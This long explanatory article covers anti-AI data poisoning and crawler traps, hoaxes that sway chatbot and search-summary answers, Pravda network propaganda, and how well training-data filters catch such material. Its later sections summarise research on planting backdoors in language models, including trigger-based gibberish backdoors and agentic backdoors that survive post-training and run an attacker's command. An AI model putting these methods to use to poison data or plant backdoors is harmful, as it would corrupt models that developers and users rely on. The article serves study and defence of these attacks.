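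Few ordinary users seem to be trying to defeat image cloaks. In the pro-AI and mixed communities on Reddit, *Anti-AI in the Wild* found only 31 posts that mentioned removing cloaks, getting around them or training on cloaked images, though people who do this have little reason to announce it.

Some newer work aims to provide evidence of copying instead of preventing it. With *FeatMark* (2026), an artist makes a private set of pictures containing a hidden mark, then publishes versions of the originals that look the same but have features, as computed by a feature extractor, similar to those of the marked set. A model trained on the published versions should reproduce the mark in its output, where software can look for it. The published pictures still rely on a small alteration, so they must withstand the same image editors that defeated earlier cloaks.

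### Traps for crawlers

A crawler trap is meant mainly to waste the time of the program that collects training data, and it doesn't have to change what a model learns. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, generates pages of text full of links to more pages of the same kind, and sends them slowly to keep the crawler waiting. It writes the text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to which words tended to follow the previous ones in some sample text. A phrase may sound normal, but a whole page makes no sense.

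Iocaine, from the same month, sits in front of an existing website and sends suspected crawlers into a maze of word lists, titles and links. Miasma, which relays crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, is closer to data poisoning. Developers of these tools can be motivated by anger as well as strategy. PC Gamer quoted the coder of an "infinite maze" for AI bots, apparently Nepenthes, as saying the work came from "sheer unadulterated rage at how things are going".

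*Anti-AI in the Wild* measured what Iocaine does to a crawler. For comparison, the researchers built an ordinary website with pages of the same size and the same number of links, which their crawler finished after 395 requests. In Iocaine's maze, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, so the queue grew faster than the crawler could work through it. When the researchers stopped at their limit of 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still in the queue.

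But that limit is also an effective defence. A crawler that gives up on any site after 1,500 pages loses at most 1,500 requests to each trap. Common Crawl's monthly releases contain about 2 billion items, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), so wasting even 0.1% of a crawl that size would take more than 1,300 traps. However, a strict limit would also cut short the crawling of large, useful sites, so developers need some way to tell those sites from traps.

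### The cost of being crawled

Some website owners have a more practical reason to resist crawlers. Theis and Wijesooriya note in *Autopoison* that AI companies looking for new text put a heavier load on the sites they collect it from, such as forums. Every request uses processing power and bandwidth that the owner pays for. A person might read five pages of a forum, while a crawler may request every discussion in the forum's history, and several companies may each send their own crawler. Crawlers don't click on advertisements, donate or answer other people's questions. They can leave a volunteer who runs a small forum with a larger hosting bill or a site that is too slow for its members.

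An owner in this position may want the crawlers gone without having an opinion about human extinction or even copyright. A trap can be the wrong tool for this, because it invites more requests that the site has to answer. It saves money only if generated pages cost less to serve than real ones and the crawler stays in the trap instead of returning to the forum. Iocaine therefore uses little computing power to generate its pages, and Nepenthes' slow replies limit how much it sends.

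Blocking is simpler, and far more sites do it than the Reddit figures suggest. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers customers a setting that blocks AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that more than a million customers had chosen to use it by July 2025. Yet Cloudflare came up only 47 times in the posts the researchers examined, about a tenth as often as Nightshade, because a one-click setting leaves people little to discuss. The study also cites earlier research on C4, a widely used collection of web text. That research found that more than 28% of C4's most important and best-maintained sources became fully off limits to crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

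Cloudflare also has a trap, AI Labyrinth, which leads unwanted crawlers through decoy pages. The maze wastes their time and can help identify them. People don't click through four levels of generated nonsense, as PC Gamer pointed out in a headline, so any visitor who does is probably a bot. Because Cloudflare sees traffic to many sites, it can use that information to recognise the bot elsewhere, which the owner of a single website can't do.

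### False pages that change an answer within a day

Cloaks and poisoned text have no effect until a developer trains a model on them, but a false page can change a chatbot's answer through retrieval as soon as a search engine finds it.

The hot-dog hoax showed that chatbots differ in how readily they accept such a page. ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search repeated the invented ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to the account that Schneier quoted. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. After the journalist added "this is not satire", the chatbots seemed to take the article more seriously for a while. They evidently assessed the source to some extent, but relied partly on its description of itself.

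Corrections can spread by the same route. After news outlets had covered the stunt, one of Schneier's readers asked Grok, another chatbot, about the champion and posted its answer. The answer cited that coverage, described the journalist as "self-proclaimed" and explained that the article was a deliberate fake.

In June 2026, members of r/poisonai moved to a much more public subject, falsely posting that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president, JD Vance, bit him. The optional AI summary on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that had been attracting people who wanted to avoid AI, repeated the story as news. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blamed both the coordinated campaign and the AI's poor handling of several sources.

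The original post was obviously a joke. One version, reprinted by AdNews, gave Vance's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet. The AI summary kept the death, the date and the disease but left out the absurd details, which shows how summarising can make a hoax more convincing.

The trick's success with Trump is also surprising, because he is one of the most reported-on people in the world and false pages usually do best where there is little competition. It probably worked because news organisations don't publish articles saying the president is still alive. AdNews reported that the false answer appeared when people asked whether he was dead. Thousands of articles about Trump implied that he wasn't, but the hoax posts contained a direct answer to the question.

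DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected the answer. Reddit took no action against r/poisonai and told AdNews that its posts were "clearly satire". That is a reasonable standard for people who read the posts, but it does not protect someone who sees only the summary. Robbie Ford, a media lecturer at Monash University, pointed out that companies also publish material to influence AI answers about their products. He said the techniques are similar, and whether people call it poisoning or a brand campaign depends on their point of view.

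Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, began hiding false data in its performance charts to stop AI companies from using its work for free, according to a user's summary on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop (*Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*). The user wrote that bots looking for frame rates, a measure of how smoothly a game runs, got cookie recipes instead. The summary names no chatbot and gives no test results, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works. PC Gamer reported a similar method from another YouTuber, who puts misleading text for AI tools in subtitle files.

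A cookie recipe is a relatively harmless poison. Someone who asks an AI which graphics card to buy and gets baking instructions knows immediately that something has gone wrong, whereas a false frame rate could cost them money. The channel's viewers still get the real numbers.

Users commenting on the Polish post argued about a related trick, fonts that show people the correct text but give software different text. One thought developers could easily defeat it. Another replied that developers would have to render each page as an image and read the words from it, which would be expensive across much of the web.

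### The same method as propaganda

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, spreads propaganda through chatbots that retrieve web pages. It has published millions of articles, mostly copied from Russian Telegram channels and state media. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council think tank's unit for investigating online influence campaigns, considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape chatbots' answers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that chatbots, Wikipedia articles and X's user-written fact checks cited the network's sites as sources.

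Researchers disagree about how well this works. ISD reports that some studies found leading chatbots repeated the network's claims up to 33% of the time, but its own research found that popular models rarely linked to the network's pages. Both findings can be right, because a chatbot may repeat a claim without citing Pravda, or pick it up from one of the channels that Pravda copies. The results also depend heavily on the questions, since a chatbot is more likely to repeat a Russian falsehood when asked about that falsehood than when asked about the war in general.

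The pranksters of r/poisonai and the propagandists of the Pravda network want opposite reactions. The pranksters succeed when people notice the error and laugh at the AI, so a correction a few weeks later does them little harm. The Pravda network needs readers to believe the answer without ever asking where it came from, so it has to stay plausible for a long time, and it publishes on an enormous scale.

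Pravda's propaganda is also easier to block than the rabies story. DFRLab points out that a company can stop its chatbot from retrieving propaganda by excluding the websites that carry it, and users would lose nothing useful if Pravda's were excluded. The rabies story was on Reddit, one of the sources that AI search tools cite most. A company could exclude only r/poisonai, but its members could post the next story elsewhere on the site, and excluding all of Reddit would remove millions of genuine discussions.

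## Whether the poison gets into training data

Poison Fountain's faulty text and code can affect a model only if developers train it on them. A public web archive has stored a little of this material, and common filters would let most of the code through. By December 2026, nobody had publicly identified any of it in a finished training dataset.

Reddit users who discuss poisoning tools and crawler traps disagree about whether the output gets into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, published in November, identified 43 threads with testable claims. In 11 threads, people said the output would pass the filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

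### How the researchers followed the output

Yage Zhang and five colleagues, most of them at a German cybersecurity research centre, tested Poison Fountain and two crawler traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain's feed, sorted them into 968 text documents and 1,003 code documents, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They generated the crawler traps' pages on their own computers.

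In a sample checked by hand, 66.5% of the 164 code documents and 69.6% of the 158 text documents had defects. Ordinary code also contains bugs, but it was not checked in the same way, so there is no figure for comparison.

The researchers also tested the filters on ordinary, unfiltered material: 2,000 files from 104 GitHub projects and 1,904 pages from Common Crawl. This comparison is needed because a filter that removes half the poison isn't detecting it if it also removes half the genuine pages.

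### What Common Crawl stored

To find out what crawlers had stored, the researchers searched Common Crawl's public index. They gathered 173 possible web addresses, mostly from Reddit, and kept the eight that people said were serving generated content. They downloaded every archived page from those addresses and counted only those that contained a tool's output. Three of the eight had such pages in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

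| Source | Pages captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes' maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made crawler trap | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The home-made trap served the same few pages under many addresses, so routine deduplication would remove most of its captures. The total also depends on which sites are counted. The researchers left out two websites run by Iocaine's developer because nobody had disclosed them in the Reddit posts being studied. Those sites had another 4,353 distinct documents in the archive, nearly eight times as many as the other three sources together. With or without them, almost all the poison found in the archive is meaningless text from crawler traps, and very little consists of Poison Fountain's more plausible errors.

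All three sources in the table belonged to the people who built the tools. Poison Fountain's plan is for other websites to pass its documents to crawlers, and one of the eight addresses was an independent site doing this. Common Crawl had no record of that site. One site is too few to judge the plan, but the study contains no example of it working as intended. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more or less than Common Crawl did.

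Propagandists have got far more material into the same archive. DFRLab found only 37 articles from the English-language site of Russia's Pravda network there in November 2024, but roughly 40,000 pages a year later. Other propaganda sites were much less successful. Common Crawl stored many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text because of how the sites were built.

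A page stored by Common Crawl may still never reach a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

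### What the filters kept

Developers pass crawled pages through a curation pipeline, a fixed series of filters. For the study, the researchers rebuilt four of these pipelines from published descriptions and software. Three process text (C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline), and each is named after the public dataset it produced. The fourth, from the StarCoder2 project, processes code.

The code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs and 95.0% of the ordinary GitHub files. Among the programs checked by hand, filtering reduced the share that were defective only from 66.5% to 65.2%. StarCoder2's filters look for problems like duplicates, automatically generated files and odd formatting. Poison Fountain's programs mostly have none of these, and 99.7% of them are valid code.

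The results for text varied much more.

| Material (% kept) | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| Real technical documentation | 55.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered web pages | 15.3 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 3.6 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Iocaine | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

C4 and FineWeb kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary web pages, mainly because both pipelines keep only English and just 28.1% of the unfiltered web pages were in English. Among the ordinary pages that passed the language check, C4 kept 46.8% and FineWeb 33.2%. C4 therefore kept the poison at about the same rate as other English pages, while FineWeb was about two and a half times as likely to keep a typical English page as a poisoned one.

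These removals don't show that FineWeb can detect the poison. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, and a single rule about the form of words accounted for 97.2% of the removals. The same rule rejects genuine documentation even more often. Of the 158 text documents that people had checked, FineWeb kept 27, and 23 of those were defective. The sample was too small for the researchers to tell whether filtering had changed the proportion of defective documents.

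DCLM-baseline's figure of 0.1% isn't evidence that the pipeline detects the poison either, because it keeps very little of any text. It kept only 1.2% of a sample that had already passed FineWeb's filters. Its last stage is a learned classifier, a small model that scores how closely a page resembles examples of good writing. Run alone, the classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 11.2% of real English web pages. In the full pipeline, earlier rules removed nearly all of the poison before it reached the classifier.

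Whether a crawler trap's pages pass the filters depends even more on their format. The researchers filled one page design with random text and varied only its format. The share of pages that passed FineWeb's filters ranged from 0% to 91.9%, although the text was equally meaningless in every version.

### Why filters don't check whether a page is right

In a tiny fraction of a second, a computer can count the words in a document, measure how often they repeat and compare the document with others. Filters based on these measurements remove most menus, spam and broken pages, which are the main problem in a raw crawl. But they can't detect that the "Fort Worth Astros" in Poison Fountain's baseball report don't exist. To do that, a filter would need information about real teams, and similar information about every other subject on the web. Rejecting pages that disagree with most others would also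 remove accurate corrections of popular mistakes.

In atomic128's Hacker News thread, one participant thought that companies could easily catch the poison by measuring how statistically strange it was. The usual measure is perplexity, which comes from the same prediction errors that a model learns from in pretraining. If a model gives each token that comes next a probability *p*, then

perplexity = *e* raised to the average of −log *p*.

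Text that the model can easily predict has a low perplexity. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for FineWeb's, so the poison looked more normal than real web pages. Technical writing is predictable, and one wrong number or team name hardly changes the average over a long document. The poison was also easier than the real text for two larger models to predict.

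Another suggestion in the thread was to have a language model read each document and decide whether it makes sense. The researchers gave six models the instructions that their human checkers had used. The best model scored 0.57 for agreement with the human verdicts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it disagreed with them on one document in five. The models were worst at noticing broken logic and misused functions, which requires understanding the whole document. All six were small or well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

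Checking every page with a better model would take a lot of computation. Running a model on a text takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train the same model on it, and a developer would have to check many pages that it later rejects. It could instead check a sample from each website and exclude any site with too many errors. That would keep out a site that serves only poison to every crawler.

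Searching for known errors doesn't work, because the feed doesn't repeat them. Every defect the human checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. A program that looked for invented names did no better, flagging 61.5% of genuine names in real code as fake because they weren't on its list.

These weaknesses are not specific to Poison Fountain. The researchers also ran the filters on poisoned documents from three published attacks and on clean versions of the same documents. Earlier experiments had shown that these attacks could change a model's behaviour. The pass rates for the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions passed more often.

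### The page in FineWeb

One page from a crawler trap got into FineWeb, a public training dataset that draws on Common Crawl's releases up to June 2025. Poison Fountain began six months later, so its absence from FineWeb is not evidence that it stays out of training data. Common Crawl had stored 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze by June 2025, and the researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from two crawls that held 36 of those pages.

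A search of more than 443 million documents found one maze page. Its text has the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The page's timestamp matched that of Common Crawl's copy to the second.

One page is about what we would expect from the filter tests, in which FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the maze pages stored in 2026. The crawl that contained the page held 34 maze pages, and 3.0% of 34 is about one. The match is a reason to trust the rebuilt pipeline, although a single page could also be luck. The find also proves that generated nonsense can get from a trap into a dataset that people use for training. We can learn little about harm from it, because one page in 443 million is negligible.

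A separate study estimated how much an attacker could get in by leaving comments on other people's websites. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, researchers replaced real comments in stored copies of web pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the public filters behind Dolma 3, a training dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed all the filters. Multiplying the three gives

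0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of all crawled pages. That sounds small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast because it assumes that an attacker could comment on every page where the researchers detected comments. Many sites require an account or have moderators who delete spam. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, so they did not test how long planted comments would last. Still, unlike Poison Fountain, the method doesn't need website owners to cooperate.

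### One terabyte a day in proportion

Current pretraining sets contain tens of trillions of tokens. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Poison Fountain aims to serve one terabyte a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, and at that rate it would take 144 days to serve 36 trillion.

The amount of poison confirmed to be in Common Crawl is tiny by comparison. If the 14 documents average 5,000 characters, they contain about 17,500 tokens in total. That would be about one token in every two billion in a training set of 36 trillion, even if every document passed the filters. About 29 million documents of that length would have to get through for the poison to make up 0.1% of the set.

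Poison Fountain's target looks hard to reach. It would have to serve about 200 million documents a day. According to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), Common Crawl's entire crawl collected 2.2 billion pages in two weeks, or about 157 million a day. AI companies' crawlers add a great deal of traffic, but they would need to direct an implausible share of it to this one project.

Participating websites would help, but a crawl takes only a limited number of pages from each. The November crawl averaged 53 pages from each of its 41.2 million hosts. At that rate, a few hundred personal websites might add tens of thousands of poisoned pages, far more than 14 but far fewer than 29 million.

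The 564 stored documents come from three unrelated tools and share no trigger phrase, so they aren't comparable to the 250 that planted a backdoor in the AISI and Anthropic tests. So few unrelated documents have no obvious way to produce a combined effect.

### What developers can do

StarCoder2's files come from public repositories, so the 93.6% pass rate applies only to poisoned code that somebody uploads to a site such as GitHub. The researchers found ten Poison Fountain programs in Common Crawl, and all ten passed the filters, but StarCoder2 would never have collected them from there. An AI developer could make uploads less effective by favouring projects that other programmers already use, since a new project full of broken code is unlikely to have many users.

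No one outside the AI companies has tested their private pipelines. DFRLab notes that Meta removes duplicates, filters pages and scores their quality before training. An anonymous participant in the Hacker News thread wrote, without offering evidence, that large companies have big data-quality teams that test which data improves a model and train smaller models to predict this. The method is plausible. Its advantage over ordinary filters is that if a source makes a small test model worse at programming, the developer can drop the source without having to find any errors in it. The test would not detect 14 bad documents in a huge collection, but the developer would have little reason to look for them.

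Developers have disclosed other practices that make them less dependent on the open web, though some of the most detailed accounts are a year or two old.

**Licensed data.** OpenAI said in its 2023 GPT-4 report that it had trained the model partly on data licensed from other companies. It has since signed agreements with Reddit and with publishers, including the Associated Press and News Corp. Saboteurs can't swap the articles in a news archive that comes directly from its publisher. The Reddit agreement offers less protection because anyone can post there, including people who want to mislead chatbots.

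**Synthetic data.** Microsoft reported in 2024 that 40% of the training data for phi-4, a fairly small model, was synthetic, meaning other models wrote it. Saboteurs can't add text to this data directly, but the models that write it may repeat falsehoods they have learned. In the study of planted comments, a model that rewrote the pages removed strings of nonsense and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, because a good rewrite preserves a page's meaning.

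Running code against tests can expose errors in it. Meta said in 2024 that it did this during post-training for its Llama 3 models. It had a model write solutions to programming problems, ran them against tests, and sent the failures back for correction. Testing all the code in pretraining data would be much harder because most files from repositories come without suitable tests. Tests could also miss an error like the wrong radius in Poison Fountain's satellite program.

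Checks on code that use fewer resources have a different problem, because genuine code fails them too. Among Python programs that used the language's standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's and 3.8% of those in The Stack, a large collection of real code, referred to something that doesn't exist in the library. Deleting every such program would remove at least as large a share of the real code as of the poison.

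Knowing where a document came from is more useful. The three sources in Common Crawl were all at addresses disclosed in public posts, so a developer who read those posts could block them without examining any text. Crawls from before December 2025 also can't contain Poison Fountain's output. But developers also need recent data, and Common Crawl had never visited about 35% of the addresses in its November crawl, so a developer can't have a record of how reliable those pages were.

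DFRLab expects smaller developers and those who release downloadable models to be the most exposed, because they rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them rigorously. Many of these developers start from the same archive, so they could share the work of checking it by compiling a single list of bad sources.

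## What poisoned data does to a model

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. Poison Fountain's operators instead want to make models worse in general. The evidence suggests that this takes a far larger share of bad data, though nobody has measured how large.

### The 250-document experiment

The often-quoted figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study that Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They normally used 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models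 and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. According to Anthropic, many other backdoors, such as those that produce faulty code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

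The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure that is high for gibberish. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly deteriorated.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training, those 250 documents had raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. For the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, they contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The attack worked at least as well on that model as on the smallest, where the poisoned share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times larger.

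Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whether the poison made up 0.1% or 5% of the text. During fine-tuning, they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

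Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Earlier research had found it harder to plant faulty code or get around a model's safety training than to produce gibberish. Anthropic also argued that an attacker's main problem is getting a chosen page into the training data, not the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee a place for one page could make it longer.

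### Why a fixed number can be enough

When a trigger is rare, almost no clean text counteracts what the poisoned documents teach the model about it. If only the 250 poisoned documents contain the trigger, the model learns what follows it entirely from them, whether the rest of the data amounts to 12 billion tokens or 260 billion.

A false fact about a familiar subject is different because its share of the relevant documents shrinks as the dataset grows. If 250 documents give the wrong radius for the Earth and 10,000 give the right one, the wrong figure appears in 2.4% of the documents that mention the radius. In a dataset 20 times larger, with 200,000 correct documents and the same 250 wrong ones, its share falls to about 0.12%.

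Souly and colleagues offer another possible reason, that larger models learn more from each example and so need fewer poisoned ones to offset the extra clean text. That may be part of the answer, but a lack of competition better explains another of their results. When they varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the size of the model, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

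A mathematical theory of collective action makes the same point more precisely. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how many gig workers would have to coordinate changes to their own data to influence a platform's algorithm. In their model, a company trains a classifier, a program that sorts items such as résumés into categories. Members of the collective add an unusual signal to their own items and give them the category they want. The collective succeeds when the finished classifier puts a new item with that signal into the chosen category. The probability of success, S(α), has a guaranteed minimum:

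S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the share of the data that comes from the collective.
- ξ (xi) is the largest share of everybody else's data that already carries the signal.
- Δ (delta) is the strength of the competition. Among items with the signal, it is the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest category and that of the collective's category, judged by everybody else's data. It is 1 when that data points with certainty to a different category.
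- ε (epsilon) describes how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. It is 0 for a perfect classifier and must be below 0.5 for the formula to work.

Take a collective that supplies one item in every 1,000, so α is 0.001, and a signal found in one in 10,000 of the other items, so ξ is 0.0001. Assume the strongest competition (Δ = 1) and a perfect classifier (ε = 0). The formula gives

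1 − (0.999 / 0.001) × 1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.90.

The collective will succeed at least 90% of the time, although it supplies only 0.1% of the data. With a less accurate classifier, where ε is 0.1, the minimum success rate falls to about 87.5%. If the signal is ten times as common, the minimum falls almost to zero. The collective might still succeed in that case, because the formula gives only the minimum success rate.

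Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, in more than 2,000 training runs. Members who could change both the résumé and its category needed fewer than 100 altered résumés for nearly perfect success, while those who could change only the text needed a few hundred. When the researchers weakened the competition by replacing some of the other categories with random ones, the collective needed fewer members.

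A collective can't easily calculate its chances of success from the formula, because it doesn't know how common its signal is in other people's data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) extends the theory to this problem. A collective with more members can use its pooled data to estimate such quantities more accurately and choose a better strategy, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

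### Why Poison Fountain is different

Poison Fountain's documents have no trigger. They are meant to spoil a model's answers to ordinary questions, so they compete with all the ordinary code and text in the training data. In the formula, a signal that every item carries has a ξ of 1. With the strongest competition and a perfect classifier, the guaranteed minimum becomes 1 − (1 − α) / α, which is above zero only when poison makes up more than half of the data. The comparison is rough because a language model is not a simple classifier, but it shows how much an attacker loses by giving up the trigger.

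Even this comparison is too favourable to Poison Fountain, because the theory assumes that every member of the collective wants the same result, and the errors in the project's documents have no common wrong answer. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when some members of a collective follow their instructions badly, for example by putting the wrong character in a résumé. In some tests, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A collective that supplied 0.5% of the data, with 40% of its members making mistakes, did worse than a collective half that size with 10% making mistakes. The websites that use Poison Fountain all draw on one feed, which solves the problem of coordinating people, but the feed varies the errors from one document to the next.

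When errors vary, each wrong answer also appears less often. Suppose that half the documents on a question give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that reproduces those frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. If the model always chooses its most likely answer, it will be right every time, even though half of its data was wrong.

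*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out this arithmetic and tests whether models prefer correct answers even without such an advantage. In its main experiments, each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. Consistent errors were more harmful than random ones. When the errors followed a rule that a model could learn, the balance between correct and false answers shifted by about 12 points, from 5 above the neutral level to 7 below it. The correct answer still had a higher probability than the particular false one in the data.

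The variation that makes Poison Fountain's output hard to filter therefore probably makes it weaker too.

Most of each poisoned document is also correct. A typical program from the feed has roughly 1,250 tokens. If five are wrong, the model can still learn from the other 1,245, which are much the same as those in a working program. At that rate, a dataset with 1% of its text from Poison Fountain would have about one wrong token in 25,000. The real number of wrong tokens per document is unknown, and a single one can ruin a program, but pretraining averages the prediction errors over all tokens. The documents in the 250-document study were much more heavily poisoned, with hundreds of tokens of gibberish in each.

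### Backdoors that survive later training

A backdoor matters only if it is still there when a company releases the model. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining some of their models on clean text, which slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to explain the differences. They did not put their models through realistic post-training.

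Post-training did not remove a more dangerous backdoor in a later experiment. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They replaced at most 0.1% of the text with poison, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. The finished models were agents that could carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. When a trigger appeared, the backdoor could make them run a command the attacker had chosen.

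With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once, so these rates overstate the risk for any single request. An agent with an 8% chance of running the command on each attempt would run it at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time. But an attacker may need only one success, and a widely used agent handles many requests.

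Post-training did surprisingly little to remove the backdoor. Before the first stage, the backdoor rarely appeared, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. After that stage, the stronger trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time, and after the next two, 91.3% and 92.7%. The clean training examples never contained the trigger, so the models never made the mistake during post-training and it was not corrected.

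The result supports Anthropic's caution about complex behaviour, since this backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish one. At 0.1%, the models processed about 100 million poisoned tokens, nearly 240 times as many as in the 250-document attack. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoning one token in 200,000, or about 2,500 documents, with the weaker trigger, and the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. They did only one training run at that dose, so the exact figure is uncertain.

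Larger models were more vulnerable in every version of the experiment. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in leading commercial models, which are many times larger. But the experiment tested only three small models, too few to establish that, and it left out a stage of training on especially good data that commercial developers often add.

The poison did no measurable harm to the models' general ability. On five standard tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to make AI worse for everybody. Hu and colleagues designed their poison to leave ordinary behaviour alone, so their experiment did not directly test Poison Fountain's method, but it shows that a model can be trained on 100 million tokens of unwanted text without becoming less capable.

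### The dose for broader damage

A small dose of false text can make a model less reliable on one subject, even without a trigger. For the Nature Medicine paper *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), researchers replaced some of the training text with medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York.

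Only one token in 100,000 was false, but the attack concentrated on medical topics, so the false text made up a much larger share of what the model learned about them. In a commercial model's training set of 36 trillion tokens, the same 0.001% would be 360 million tokens, or about 288,000 documents as long as a typical Poison Fountain program. That is about 20,000 times the amount of the project's output confirmed in Common Crawl. The researchers also proposed a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. It suits medicine better than most subjects, because few others have such a complete reference.

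*Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact consistently helped models learn it, and removing them had the opposite effect. But models still failed to learn some facts despite the added documents, and learned others despite the removals. A saboteur who publishes a falsehood many times therefore can't be sure that a model will repeat it.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) comes closer to what activists do, because its poison is real misinformation collected from Facebook and can affect any answer on the subject. But all the documents contain the same false relationship, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are unrelated to each other.

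Comparing percentages from different experiments can be misleading. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers gave an existing model extra training only on true and false versions of the facts they were testing. False statements made up between 10% and 100% of the poisoned training text, but those percentages are shares of text about the tested facts, while the medical study's 0.001% is a share of a whole dataset.

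The nearest evidence on programming ability comes from fine-tuning. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to let programmers publish code that people could use but that companies would gain nothing from training on without permission. They added short fragments that run without changing what a program does, and the altered programs all still worked. When they altered 10% of the programs, fine-tuning on the collection no longer meaningfully improved models' ability to write code. They used 100,000 Java functions and tested models with about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

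An older method, CoProtector, damages the programs themselves. It can break their syntax, insert pieces of other programs, disguise the names in them or reverse the meaning of their comments. Xiao and colleagues found that it stopped models from improving at programming only when it had altered the whole collection. Models still got clearly better when only part of the data was altered.

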